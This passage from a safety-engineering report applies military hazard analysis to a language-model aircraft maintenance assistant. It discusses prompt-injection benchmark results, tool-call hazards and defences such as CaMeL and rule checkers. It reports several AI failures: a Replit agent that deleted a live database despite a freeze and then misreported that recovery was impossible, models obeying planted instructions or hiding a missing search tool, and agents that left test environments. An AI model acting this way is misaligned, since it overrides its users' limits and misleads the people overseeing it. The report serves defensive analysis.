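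MCP also has optional *annotations* that let a server describe a tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat, or able to reach outside its local environment. *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026) counts five separate proposals for new annotations. The annotation on outside reach matters most for inputs, because it concerns what a tool's output might contain. The post advises treating anything a tool treats as external as a possible source of untrusted content.

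This is sound advice, but "external" is ambiguous. The fault reports in the example are stored on an internal system, yet a visiting contractor may have typed them or pasted in text from an email. The analyst should ask who can write to a source as well as where it is stored.

Stacklok, a company that sells tools for managing MCP servers, points out that an untrusted server can label a tool read-only and still let it delete data. Such annotations are therefore not guarantees of the kind that suppliers record under Def Stan 00-56. They become useful evidence only after somebody independent has checked the server.

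### Guide words for one retrieved passage

This analysis covers the passage on hinge bolts, which is meant to give the model the torque currently specified for this door on this aircraft. It adds "superseded", "irrelevant" and "hostile" to the usual guide words to suit retrieved text. The causes and figures are invented.

| Guide word and deviation | Cause | Likely effect | Detection | Safeguard |
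|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing: no passage on the hinge | The page is a scanned drawing with no searchable text | The model gives a plausible figure from its training | Easy, if the program checks for a source | Give no torque without a source |
| Superseded: issue 7 comes back | The library never removed it | Answer of 35; bolts too loose | Possible, by checking the issue number | Search only issues in force |
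| Late: an urgent correction is not yet in the index | The index updates overnight | Answer follows the old text | None from the passage itself | Check a live list of corrections |
| Subtly wrong: 45 has become 65 | Software misread the scanned page | Bolts too tight | Hard, because 65 is believable | Show the engineer the original page |
| Irrelevant: the passage covers a landing-gear door | Similar wording | A correct torque for the wrong door | Possible, if the heading is visible | Filter by part number |
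| Hostile: the text aims to steer the model | Somebody planted it in a fault report or web page | The model may close an order for unfinished work | Unreliable | Screen the text and limit what tool calls can do |

A passage that arrives late resembles the late door report. If the index updates every 24 hours and corrections appear at random times, the average delay before the assistant can find a correction is 12 hours, and an engineer checking a paper bulletin board might learn of it sooner.

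A missing passage is dangerous because the model can still carry on after an empty search. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the model gets a task that would normally need a web search, but the search tool is unavailable. The testers count how often the final message does not disclose this. At the highest reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. This test covers the easier version of the problem, because a search tool that works but returns the wrong passages gives the model much less evidence that something is wrong.

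Only the hazard in the hostile row requires an attacker. Defences that look for planted instructions would not catch the superseded, misread or irrelevant passages, because they are ordinary maintenance text. In an assistant that reads mostly internal manuals, those passages may well cause more wrong answers than attackers do.

### Prompt injection and how often it works

*Prompt injection* is the use of text to make a model follow instructions it should not. In a *direct* attack, the user tries to override the developers' instructions. In an *indirect* attack, someone puts instructions in material that the model will read while working for someone else. Indirect attacks matter more at the retrieval interface because they can happen without the engineer or the developers doing anything wrong.

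Much of the public evidence comes from Gray Swan, a security company that runs competitions with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several model developers. Participants try to plant text that makes a model leak private data, destroy data, compromise a system or make a payment. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026.

Gray Swan turns the successful attacks into a fixed benchmark. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) describes an early version, which sampled up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and harmful behaviour, giving 2,679 attacks across 41 behaviours. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 uses a later set of 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, which Gray Swan chose because they tended to work on more than one model.

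Anthropic also reports tests with *adaptive* attackers, which improve their attacks by trial and error. Fable 5.1's results vary widely from test to test. The added safeguards are mainly *probes*, which check tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Design | Success without added safeguards | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | Fixed attacks, 15 attempts | 1.0% chance of at least one success | Not tested |
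| Coding, earlier attacker | 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 9.26% of attempts | 2.05% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 56.87% of attempts | 12.80% |
| Operating a computer by screen | 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 0.07% of attempts | 0.07% |
| Web browsing | 110 scenarios, 10 attempts each | 2.64% of attempts | 0% |

The stronger coding attacker succeeded at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios, and in 36 with the probes on. Anthropic considers this test much harsher than real conditions, because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same scenarios and allowed it many tries. A real attacker usually knows the target system less well and risks detection with each attempt. These limits would protect the maintenance assistant less if a disgruntled employee with access to it wrote the planted text.

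All the successful attacks behind the 56.87% were on an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's products divert requests that look like dangerous cybersecurity work to that model, and about 64% of the requests in this test went there. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A safeguard against misuse had thus increased the exposure to prompt injection, which is the kind of side effect analysts are supposed to look for under item g of Task 205. The lack of successful attacks on Fable 5.1 is weaker evidence than it seems, because a classifier decided which requests it would answer and may have diverted the most effective attacks.

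None of the 1,100 attack attempts in web browsing succeeded, but attempts within a scenario are so alike that the 110 scenarios are a fairer sample. Zero successes in 110 independent scenarios would still be consistent with a true success rate of nearly 3%. Anthropic also developed these attacks against an older model, so they may not be the most effective ones against the model tested.

OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra show a similar spread. On 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's competitions, attackers had an 8.5% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own automated tests of indirect attacks, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of the time, up from 96.23%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out that such figures are rates per test attempt, not the probability of a real breach.

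In another of OpenAI's tests, an agent with a browsing task could not reach the internet but could find a simulated message board full of improper instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of samples. GPT-6 Astra used the board in 27% of samples but never followed the instructions.

Models have clearly become harder to attack. Strong Gray Swan attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time on one attempt and 33.6% within ten, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Fable 5.1's figures on the current benchmark are 0.1% and 0.7%. The attacks differ, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

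A model's score can also get worse when only the test changes. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives Claude Opus 5 an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's test. Anthropic later reported 4.8% for the same model, after adding 670 attacks and starting to count answers from the fallback models. The type of task matters as much as the model. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test, but that attacks through a graphical interface had a 78.6% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts. A team building the maintenance assistant should therefore test it with its own index, tools and work orders, and use published rates as a rough guide to choosing an initial model.

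These figures are from September, and developers replace models quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks after the one for Fable 5.1, reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviews an even newer model from November.

There is much less public evidence of actual harm. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* relays a case from a blog post by the security company Obsidian, in which a large financial firm found that its customer service agent had been leaking account data for weeks through prompt injection, and regulators fined the firm millions of dollars. The firm is unnamed, it is unclear whether the planted text came from a retrieved document or a customer's message, and Obsidian has a commercial interest in publicizing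 such cases. If the account is accurate, the most worrying detail is that the leak lasted for weeks. The agent presumably kept answering customers normally, so nothing looked wrong.

### Can safety practice deal with hostile inputs?

Hazard analysis was developed for accidents, and its treatment of probability is its weakest part when applied to the text a language model reads. Unlike a worn relay, an attacker can time a failure to do the most harm, repeat the attempt and learn from each refusal. The attacker also chooses the number of attempts, whereas the weapons programme could choose the number of releases from the weapons bay. In both cases, a small chance of failure each time adds up over many repetitions.

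Attacks also undermine the assumption that failures are independent. The same planted paragraph can reach every assistant that reads the page, so maintenance bases far apart could close the wrong work orders on the same day. Safeguards might also fail together. In Anthropic's strongest arrangement, called auto mode, the probes check incoming text and a separate classifier blocks dangerous tool calls. Anthropic argues that an attack would have to defeat both independently. As with the pilot's consent button, an analyst should ask whether the second check relies on the same information as the first. If the classifier also reads the hostile passage, one text might mislead both.

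Other parts of the practice carry over well. The severity of flying with loose hinge bolts is the same whether a stale page or a malicious one caused the work order to be closed, and analysts can trace the chain from input to mishap in the same way. The software criticality index of MIL-STD-882E suits prompt injection better than a probability does because it needs no failure rate, especially as OpenAI has admitted, according to The Decoder, that the problem may never be fully solved.

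Security engineers have their own guide words. Huang and colleagues use STRIDE, whose six prompts are spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. A team could apply these to the same 17 flows, in the same meeting, and record the results in the same hazard log. The log would then list "hostile passage" as a causal factor alongside "superseded passage", with its own safeguards. Keeping two separate logs would risk the same problem as when two programmes each record half of a hazard.

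In the hazard log, each entry for a hostile input would need a date for retesting with new attacks, whether or not anything in the system has changed. Safety engineers normally reopen an entry when somebody changes the design or its use. But a hostile input can become more dangerous while the assistant, the manuals and the tools stay the same, because somebody elsewhere has found a better attack.

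## A language model's tool calls

In the maintenance assistant, a hostile or out-of-date passage can do damage only once the model makes a tool call and the tool server acts on it. An analyst can therefore treat each tool call as a software command to perform a function, like the commands the stores computer sends to the rack. MIL-STD-882E doesn't mention tool calls, so the ratings below are inferences from its definitions.

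The most dangerous call in the example closes a work order. If the assistant closes the order after an engineer has left a bay door's hinge bolts loose, the records show a finished job and the aircraft goes back on the flying schedule. The door could then come off in flight, which is a Catastrophic mishap.

Guide words work well here because a tool call is a single message with only a few fields.

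| Guide word and deviation | Cause | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Omission: no call after the job is finished | The tool server is offline | The aircraft stays on the ground unnecessarily |
| Commission: a call that nobody asked for | A passage reads like an instruction | The order closes on unfinished work |
| Early: a call before the inspection | The model treats "bolts fitted" as "job done" | The order closes before anyone checks the torque |
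| Wrong value: a different order number | The model copies the number from an old fault report | Another aircraft's order closes |
| Repeated: the same call arrives twice | The program gets no reply and tries again | An order that an inspector has reopened closes again |

In the last row, the only malfunction needed is one lost reply. The assistant correctly closes an order at 10:00, but the confirmation never arrives. At 10:01 an inspector finds a loose bolt and reopens the order. At 10:02 the program repeats its call, as its specification requires, closing the order again. The tool's owner may have labelled the tool safe to repeat, since closing a closed order changes nothing. One remedy is to include the order's version number in each call, so that the server can refuse the call if somebody has changed the order in the meantime.

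### Three designs for closing a work order

In the simplest design, the assistant closes the order itself. If nothing can catch a mistake before the aircraft flies, the software is in control category 1. An independent check can move it to category 2, but only if the check runs before the flight. Suppose the assistant closes an order at 16:00 and the aircraft takes off at 18:00. A program that compares orders with inspection records at 22:00 would run too late to count. It would count if it had to run before anybody could clear the aircraft for flight. The software criticality index is 1 in either category.

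In another design, the assistant can only request closure, and an inspector measures the bolts and completes the action. A separate program also reads the torque wrench's electronic record and blocks the closure if the value is missing or wrong. This can qualify for category 3, with an index of 2, if both protections are independent of the assistant. The inspector's check is not independent if the inspector asks the assistant for the correct torque. The assistant may give 35 newton metres, from the superseded manual, and the inspector would then accept bolts tightened to the same wrong value.

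In the third design, the assistant has no tool for closing the order. It drafts a note that suggests closing it, and the engineers follow their usual inspection procedure. The software is in category 4, with an index of 3, if no one has to act on the assistant's output to prevent a mishap. It can easily stop meeting that condition without being changed, if the workshop drops its inspection because the suggestions are usually right or relies on the assistant to point out unfinished steps.

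| Design | Category | Index | Minimum analysis | Risk recorded if the work is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closes the order | 1, or 2 with a timely check | 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code | High |
| Requests closure, with an inspector and a record check | 3 | 2 | Requirements, architecture and design | Serious |
| Only suggests closure | 4 | 3 | Requirements and architecture | Medium |

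An open work order keeps the aircraft on the ground, so closing it removes a physical protection. This supports placing the software in category 1, although a contractor could object that the Department of Defense defines that category in terms of authority over hardware and that a work order is only a record. Even if the objection were accepted, the software could hardly go lower than category 2 without redundant protection, and category 2 has the same index for a Catastrophic mishap.

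### Why the rating belongs to the tool

The same language model appears in all three designs, and its index ranges from 1 to 3. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities tell analysts to assign an index to each software function, using the worst consequence if that function fails. The worst outcome of closing an order for a torn seat cover might be Negligible, so even an assistant that does this on its own would get an index of 4. Adding a tool can change these ratings, but replacing the model with a more accurate one does not.

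But a model makes it hard to keep the functions apart. Engineers of ordinary software can put a critical function in its own module and concentrate their work there, whereas one network produces all of the assistant's calls, so text it reads while searching for a seat cover can affect what it does with a bay door. It seems safest to give the model the most demanding index of any tool it can use. A broad tool, such as one that runs any command on the records database, would then give the model an index of 1, because it can close any order even if there is no separate tool for closing orders.

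Developers could reduce this burden by running separate copies of the model, each with its own tools and input. The copy that answers questions about seat covers could not close a safety-critical order.

### An index of 1 with no code to read

An index of 1 requires someone to analyse the code. The Joint Services guide lists questions for this analysis, and several show what makes it difficult.

| Question | Tool server and orchestrating program | Model |
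|---|---|---|
| Is the intended function coded correctly? | An analyst can read the closing routine | No line states when to close an order |
| Is the logic as simple as necessary? | An analyst can simplify it | The behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers |
| Does the code account for abnormal inputs? | The server accepts a few fields with fixed formats | The input can be almost any text |
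| Is there any unintended functionality? | An analyst can look for unused routines | The model has many abilities that maintenance doesn't need |

A language model runs on code that multiplies and adds its learned numbers. Analysts can check that code for errors, such as two processes changing the same data at once, but finding none would not help them predict when the model will close an order.

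Like any missing index 1 work, the gap counts as a High risk. More funding can't close it, so the program manager must change the design, seek approval for different tasks, or ask the head of acquisition to accept the risk.

Even the inspector design may have the same problem, because an index of 2 still requires analysis of the design. Engineers can describe how many layers the network has and how they connect, but this doesn't explain how a requirement such as "never close an uninspected order" becomes behaviour. On a strict reading, that gap is a Serious risk. Engineers can clearly complete the required analysis only for the design in which the assistant just makes suggestions.

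### American proposals for machine learning

The Air Force drafted a revision of the standard in January 2021, with a cover letter that called the existing guidance on AI "woefully lacking". *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023) reports that the draft's AI criticality matrix and index were both unfinished. By October 2024, an online course for defence engineers included lessons on an "AI/Machine Learning Safety Function Criticality Index" and on evidence for AI level-of-rigor tasks (DeLuca and Vega, 2024, *Defense Acquisition University Courses on Artificial Intelligence and System Safety Engineering*). The course therefore covers a kind of index that the standard still does not include.

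Green also describes 14 tasks by Bruce Nagy, a Navy research engineer, that cover requirements, architecture, algorithm design, algorithm code and testing. Which tasks apply depends on how much confidence the programme needs. In an earlier paper, *Tips for CDRLs/Requirements when Acquiring/Developing AI-Enabled Systems* (2022), Nagy says the developer must justify using AI instead of conventional software, and justify its level of autonomy over a lower one. The developer must also consider whether a person or conventional technology could act as a guard. Nagy derived the tasks from a mock-up with two delivery robots and a route planner, so they are untested on anything like the maintenance assistant. But the question about autonomy applies directly to the assistant. Letting the model close an order instead of marking it "ready for inspection" may save an engineer only a few seconds.

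The Army's Aviation and Missile Command has been adapting its rules to AI. Mutuel's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* lists changes to the criteria for control authority, severity, rigor and defects. The scheme has three levels of AI authority: assistance to a person, human-AI teaming, and advanced automation. It divides the highest level into decisions that people can override and those they can't. This resembles the division between categories 2 and 1, except that the right to override a decision is of little use without the time and information to do so.

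The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) states that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Its reasons include unpredictable outputs, sensitivity to small changes in input, and frequent system changes. It recommends involving testers earlier and supplementing tests with *formal methods*, which use mathematical proof to check behaviour. It leaves problems specific to testing generative AI, which includes language models, to later editions.

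*System Safety Process for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Uncrewed Systems*, by Devoid and Middendorf of the safety contractor A-P-T Research, proposes a separate safety process for machine learning. The process examines the training data, the model, its place in the wider system, and the *operating domain*, the conditions in which the model is supposed to work. There is a strong case for examining the data when a contractor trains its own image classifier. But a team that rents a general-purpose language model usually can't see the training data, and the operating domain is hard to define when engineers can type anything. The paper's other remedy is *guardrails*, software controls that stop outputs outside set limits, and these are more practical for that team.

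In their Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Managing the Development and Integration of AI-Based Mission Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Fasano and Silva (2026) argue that programmes should use hazards to derive formal requirements for what an AI system must never do, and enforce them in a separate "sidecar" component. Developers can then update the AI without changing the prohibitions. For the assistant, one such requirement would be "never close a safety-critical order without a signed inspection". The thesis is a conceptual study of underwater drones and does not measure how well a sidecar works.

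### What testing and interpretability could replace

A programme can get approval for its own level-of-rigor tasks, so it could propose testing in place of code analysis. Tests of a maintenance assistant cost much less than releases from an aircraft. To show with 95% confidence that the model wrongly closes fewer than one order in 10,000, testers need to run about 30,000 realistic jobs without an error. If each simulated job takes one minute and 100 run at once, the tests take five hours.

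Making the tests realistic is harder. Thirty thousand variations on 100 job cards are closer to 100 independent tests than to 30,000. The result also applies only to the model, instructions, document index and tools that the team tested, and it provides little evidence of how the system would perform against an attacker who is looking for exceptions.

*Interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a network, might replace part of the design analysis. Suppose researchers found an internal signal that reliably appeared when the model represented an inspection as outstanding. A monitor could hold any call to close an order when that signal was present, and testers could look for jobs in which an inspection was outstanding but the signal was absent. This would be useful evidence, but it would not list all the conditions under which the model closes an order, which an analyst hopes to get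 from code.

Analysts can also avoid estimating the model's error rate. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities advise analysts to set the probability of software failure to 1 when they use a fault tree to study a design. The tree then shows how much the rest of the system protects people if the software always fails.

For example, suppose engineers leave bolts loose in one job in 1,000, and an inspector and the record check each miss one loose set in 100, independently of each other. These figures are invented. The last column of the table shows a worse case, where the assistant also gives the engineer the wrong torque every time.

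| Design | Flights with loose bolts if every closing decision is wrong | If every torque answer is wrong too |
|---|---|---|
| Closes alone | 1 job in 1,000 | Every job |
| Closes, with a record check before flight | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Requests closure, with an inspector and a record check | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Only suggests, with the usual inspector | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |

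The assistant that only suggests closure has an index of 3, and the one that closes orders subject to a record check has an index of 1, but the first is no safer here. The index measures how much authority the software has, and taking authority away from the model doesn't add a barrier. A programme that chose the suggestion-only design for its lighter paperwork might still benefit from the record check.

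### Safeguards in order of preference

The standard's ranking of safeguards carries over to tools with little change.

| Preference | Safeguard for the closing tool | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminate the hazard | Remove the tool, and any other tool that could do the same thing | Engineers must close orders by hand |
| Change the design | Narrow the tool's permissions so that it can only mark an order "ready for inspection" | Somebody may widen the permissions later |
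| Add an engineered feature | Have the tool server reject a closure without a signed inspection | The signature may be for the wrong job |
| Warn | Alert an inspector when the assistant closes an order | The inspector may see the alert after take-off |
| Rely on procedures and training | Tell the model never to close such orders, or have an engineer approve each call | The model or the engineer may get it wrong |

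Putting the model's written instructions in the bottom row is a judgement, since the standard's discussion of signs and training is about people. But instructions to a model work in much the same way. They make the right behaviour more likely but don't prevent the wrong behaviour, so they should not be the only safeguard against a Catastrophic mishap.

Approval also becomes less reliable the more often it is required. If an engineer approves 200 calls a day and one in 1,000 is wrong, the engineer will see a wrong call about once every five working days, among roughly 1,000 good ones. Asking for approval only when an order is safety-critical would leave the engineer fewer calls to read and more time for each. As with the pilot's consent, each approval should cover only one exact call.

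An accident in July 2025 shows the difference between an instruction and a barrier. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit. He had declared a freeze on changes and repeatedly told the agent to respect it, but the agent ran commands that deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then wrongly told Lemkin that the data could not be restored. Lemkin published the exchanges, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable.

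The freeze counts as an instruction in the table, and the agent's permissions still let it delete live data. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones and working on a mode that lets the agent plan without changing anything. Both measures rank higher in the table than another instruction would have. Nobody was hurt, and a single case can't show how often agents do this, but the same combination of broad permissions and a written prohibition could easily occur in a maintenance system.

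AI agents have also left the test environments meant to contain them, so an analyst should list both the tools an agent's developers gave it and everything its network connection can reach.

### Rules outside the model

The most promising safeguards for tools that a programme wants to keep are in the middle of the ranking. If the tool server rejects every closure without a signed inspection, a short piece of ordinary code makes the final decision instead of the model. Analysts can read that code and could use formal methods to prove that no sequence of calls bypasses the rule. The code becomes safety-critical software, so it needs the full level of rigor, and the safeguard still depends on the inspection record being accurate.

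System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is one way to find the rules. Mutuel reports that applying it to the Army's planned family of new aircraft revealed missing interfaces and produced test cases that several disciplines could use, but warns that it is not a complete solution for AI. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi et al., 2026) proposes using STPA to find the hazards in an agent's work, then turning the resulting requirements into enforceable rules on the order of tool calls and the movement of data. Tools would carry labels for their capabilities, the confidentiality of their data and how far to trust them. Wrong labels would undermine the rules, so someone independent would have to check the labels.

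There is some evidence that such rules work. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a small language in which each rule has a triggering event, conditions to check and an action to enforce, such as stopping the call or asking a person. In tests of agents that write and run code, the rules prevented more than 90% of unsafe actions, and checking them took milliseconds. Rules written by a language model instead of people identified about 87% of the risky code. These are good results for a safeguard that adds so little delay, but a rule can stop only what its writer foresaw, and a missed call could do serious harm if it opened a bay door.

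Another approach restores the separation between data and commands that a language model normally lacks. Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, describe a system called CaMeL. Suppose an engineer asks the assistant to request closure of an order if the recorded torque matches the manual. It would work like this:

1. One model sees only the engineer's request and writes a short program: find the specified torque, read the recorded torque, compare them, and request closure if they match.
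2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the retrieved passages and extracts the number.
3. An interpreter runs the program, keeps track of where each value came from, and blocks any call that breaks a rule about how such values may be used.

A planted sentence such as "close all open orders" cannot add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never saw the sentence. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with this protection, compared with 84% for an undefended system. It also used nearly three times as many tokens, the units of text that models process, which raises the cost of each job.

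Losing seven tasks in 100 seems reasonable for a tool that can let an unsafe aircraft fly, and an engineer can do those tasks by hand. CaMeL protects against commands hidden in data but doesn't ensure that the data is correct. If the second model reads issue 7 of the manual, it will extract 35 newton metres, the program will compare that with a recorded torque of 35, and the assistant will request closure as the engineer asked.

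## Applications that use a language model's output

The maintenance assistant could cause harm even without tools, because other software can act on what it writes. It sends job summaries to an application that plans which aircraft will be available. Suppose each summary contains an aircraft number, a job status and the hours of work left, and one gives 2 hours for a door refit that needs 20. The open work order should keep the aircraft on the ground. But the base may already have promised the aircraft for a mission, and engineers in a hurry are more likely to leave a hinge bolt loose.

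In this example, a developer trained the model, a builder turned it into the maintenance assistant, and a supplier wrote the planning application. The developer sells the same model to banks, schools and software firms, so it cannot list the applications that will use the output. The builder knows the planning application but cannot tell from inspecting the model whether its next estimate will be wrong.

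Def Stan 00-56, a Ministry of Defence standard, allows for suppliers in the same position as a model's developer. A winch maker, for example, can state load limits but cannot judge the risk in service. But a winch has few uses and stays the same after delivery, whereas a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and a developer that runs it on its own computers can replace it overnight.

### Three records for the maintenance assistant

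The table applies the three records in clause 7 of Def Stan 00-56 to the assistant. A commercial developer has probably never signed a contract with that clause, so the middle column lists what a builder should ask for.

| Record | Developer, about the model | Builder, about the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| What others need to know | Test results, known weaknesses, longest input | Where each field comes from and how old it can be |
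| What it assumes about others | A competent person reviews any output that affects safety | The planning application never treats a summary as permission to fly |
| What others may assume | A named version stays the same until its withdrawal date | The hours field contains a whole number or "unknown" |

These records conflict because the developer assumes that a person reviews the output, but the assistant sends its summaries straight to the planning application. The builder has to add a reviewer or another check that does the same job.

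The planning supplier should also depend on the model for as little as possible. The maintenance records system already sends it the status of every work order, so the model's summary can leave the status out. This removes one way for the model to be wrong, with almost no drawback. Only the hours estimate still has to come from the model, because the records system doesn't hold one.

### Four statements and how to check them

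The table gives a sample statement on each of four subjects, with invented figures.

| Subject | Statement | Can anyone verify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Fewer than 1 estimate in 1,000 is more than a day too short | Yes, for one version and for jobs like those in the test |
| Refusal | If nothing in the records supports an estimate, the field reads "unknown" | Partly, by deleting entries from test jobs and counting the guesses |
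| Output format | The field contains a whole number from 0 to 500, or "unknown" | Yes, for every message |
| Notice of changes | The developer keeps the version unchanged and gives 60 days' notice before withdrawing it | The notice, yes; the absence of changes, only indirectly |

The format statement is the strongest because ordinary code can check each summary and block any that breaks the rule. The builder can therefore guarantee the format even if the developer doesn't. But the check doesn't test whether a value is correct, so it would accept either 2 hours or 20.

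Confirming the accuracy statement with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 realistic test jobs without a serious error. The interface also needs a refusal statement and a limit on unnecessary refusals. Without that limit, a model that always answered "unknown" would pass both tests but be useless to the planners.

An unannounced change to the model is hard to detect from outside. Suppose the builder reruns 200 test jobs every night, and a change raises the rate of serious errors from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. If errors are independent, the first run after the change has an 87% chance of containing at least one. But the unchanged model would also produce at least one on 18% of nights, so a single error is only weak evidence of a change. A builder that runs the model on its own computers can compare the model's files with the originals, but only if the developer releases those files.

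### What developers publish

Developers publish some of this information in *system cards*, which report tests of a new model, and in *usage policies*, which set rules for customers. Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act also requires developers to give companies that build on a general-purpose model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations, though some open-source models are exempt. Annex XII lists the minimum information developers must provide.

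| Statement | System card | Usage policy | EU documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Results on tests that the developer chose | Usually nothing | A general account of limitations, with no required error rate |
| Refusal | Some tests of guessing and of harmful requests | Uses that the developer forbids | No required figure |
| Output format | Usually little | Usually nothing | Format and maximum size of inputs and outputs |
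| Notice of changes | A new card for a new model | Usually nothing | The developer must keep it up to date, with no set notice period |

Developers often announce withdrawal dates separately and let customers choose a dated version of a model. A builder can therefore fill in much of the developer's column, but most of the entries will be descriptions rather than commitments. A test result in a system card is evidence about the model on the day of the test, and the developer does not normally promise that customers will get the same result.

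Usage policies are the closest thing to the record of assumptions. A rule that a qualified person must review high-stakes output, for example, states an assumption about use as a duty on the customer. The rule protects the developer legally, but the planning supplier learns of it only if the builder passes it on.

The EU rules have limited force in this example, because the Act excludes AI systems made solely for military purposes and Britain is outside the EU. But a developer that sells the same model in the EU still has to write the documentation, so a British builder can ask for a copy.

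A published accuracy figure may change after release. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) compared archived copies of the launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra. The hallucination rate, meaning how often the model states false things as fact, was 4.2% in the early copies and 2% about two hours after the last of them. The figure for the older GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of the performance customers would get. That may well be right, but a builder who had copied the first number into a safety document would have had to notice the correction. A usable accuracy statement includes the test, the settings and the date along with the number.

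### Believable wrong answers

The receiving application can handle a missing or malformed estimate fairly easily, by leaving the aircraft off the schedule and asking an engineer. A wrong number in the right format is like the subtly wrong door report, because nothing in the message shows that it is wrong. How often a model produces such numbers depends heavily on what it does when it doesn't know the answer.

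Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from an independent testing firm, measures this with factual questions from fields such as law, health and engineering. Its hallucination rate is

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The rate excludes correct answers, so it describes only what happens when the model fails to give the right answer. In autumn 2026 the lowest rate was 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Artificial Analysis also publishes accuracy and a net score, which appears to be the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. If so, the missing figures for two leading models can be calculated from the published ones.

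| Per 100 questions | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | About 59 | 68 |
| Wrong | About 5 | About 22 |
| Partial or no answer | About 37 | About 10 |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | About 69% |
| Share of full answers that are wrong | About 7% | About 24% |

The first column adds up to 101 because of rounding. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the benchmark, so a person who checks every answer might prefer it. The planning application can't check answers, so the last row matters more for it, and Carbon does much better on that row.

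The rates differ so much partly because answering correctly and declining to guess are separate abilities, and developers probably train for them to different degrees. The formula also widens the spread, because a model that answers more questions correctly has fewer left in the denominator, and those are likely to be the hardest.

A developer's past record is a poor guide to how often its newer models guess. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark, Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus led the overall ranking because it guessed less, while the models from OpenAI and xAI ranked where they did mainly because of their accuracy. A year later, an Anthropic model leads on accuracy and guesses on about two-thirds of the questions it can't answer correctly.

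A measured hallucination rate depends on the test as well as the model. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 51% on this benchmark, while OpenAI published a rate of 2%. The two figures need not conflict, because they come from different tests. But a contract that specified only a "hallucination rate below 5%", without naming the test, would be almost meaningless.

These rates don't apply directly to the maintenance assistant, which works from retrieved records instead of memory, but they indicate the size of the problem. If they did apply, and the records gave no basis for an estimate in 100 jobs, a model with a 4% rate would invent about four estimates and one with a 51% rate about 51.

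The builder can reduce the danger without changing the model. Def Stan 00-56 has contractors look for observable signs of failure that can be used to trigger a safeguard. A missing source is one such sign. The assistant could name the log entry behind each estimate, and ordinary code could check that the entry exists and contains the same number. This would catch most invented estimates, but not a correct quotation from an entry that is wrong or out of date.

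### An early hazard analysis of a language model

OpenAI faced the problem of unknown applications several years earlier. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) analysed Codex, a model that wrote code for outside developers. Its method was based on the system and subsystem hazard analyses, and its probability levels came from MIL-STD-882E.

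They made two main changes. Hazard analysts normally start with some knowledge of how a system fails, but nobody had that knowledge for Codex, so the team first tested what the model could do. They also widened the severity categories. They counted discrimination and manipulation as "critical", along with injury, and recognised a loss called "consequential error", in which false information leads people or institutions into harmful decisions. The 2-hour estimate would fit that description.

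In one of their sample entries, a programmer gives Codex code that contains a bug. Codex adds more defects as it completes the code, and the finished program endangers its users. The initial rating was 2B, which under the team's rules meant stopping operations at once. Code-checking tools, training against bad suggestions and better documentation lowered the rating to 2C, which senior managers could accept or reject.

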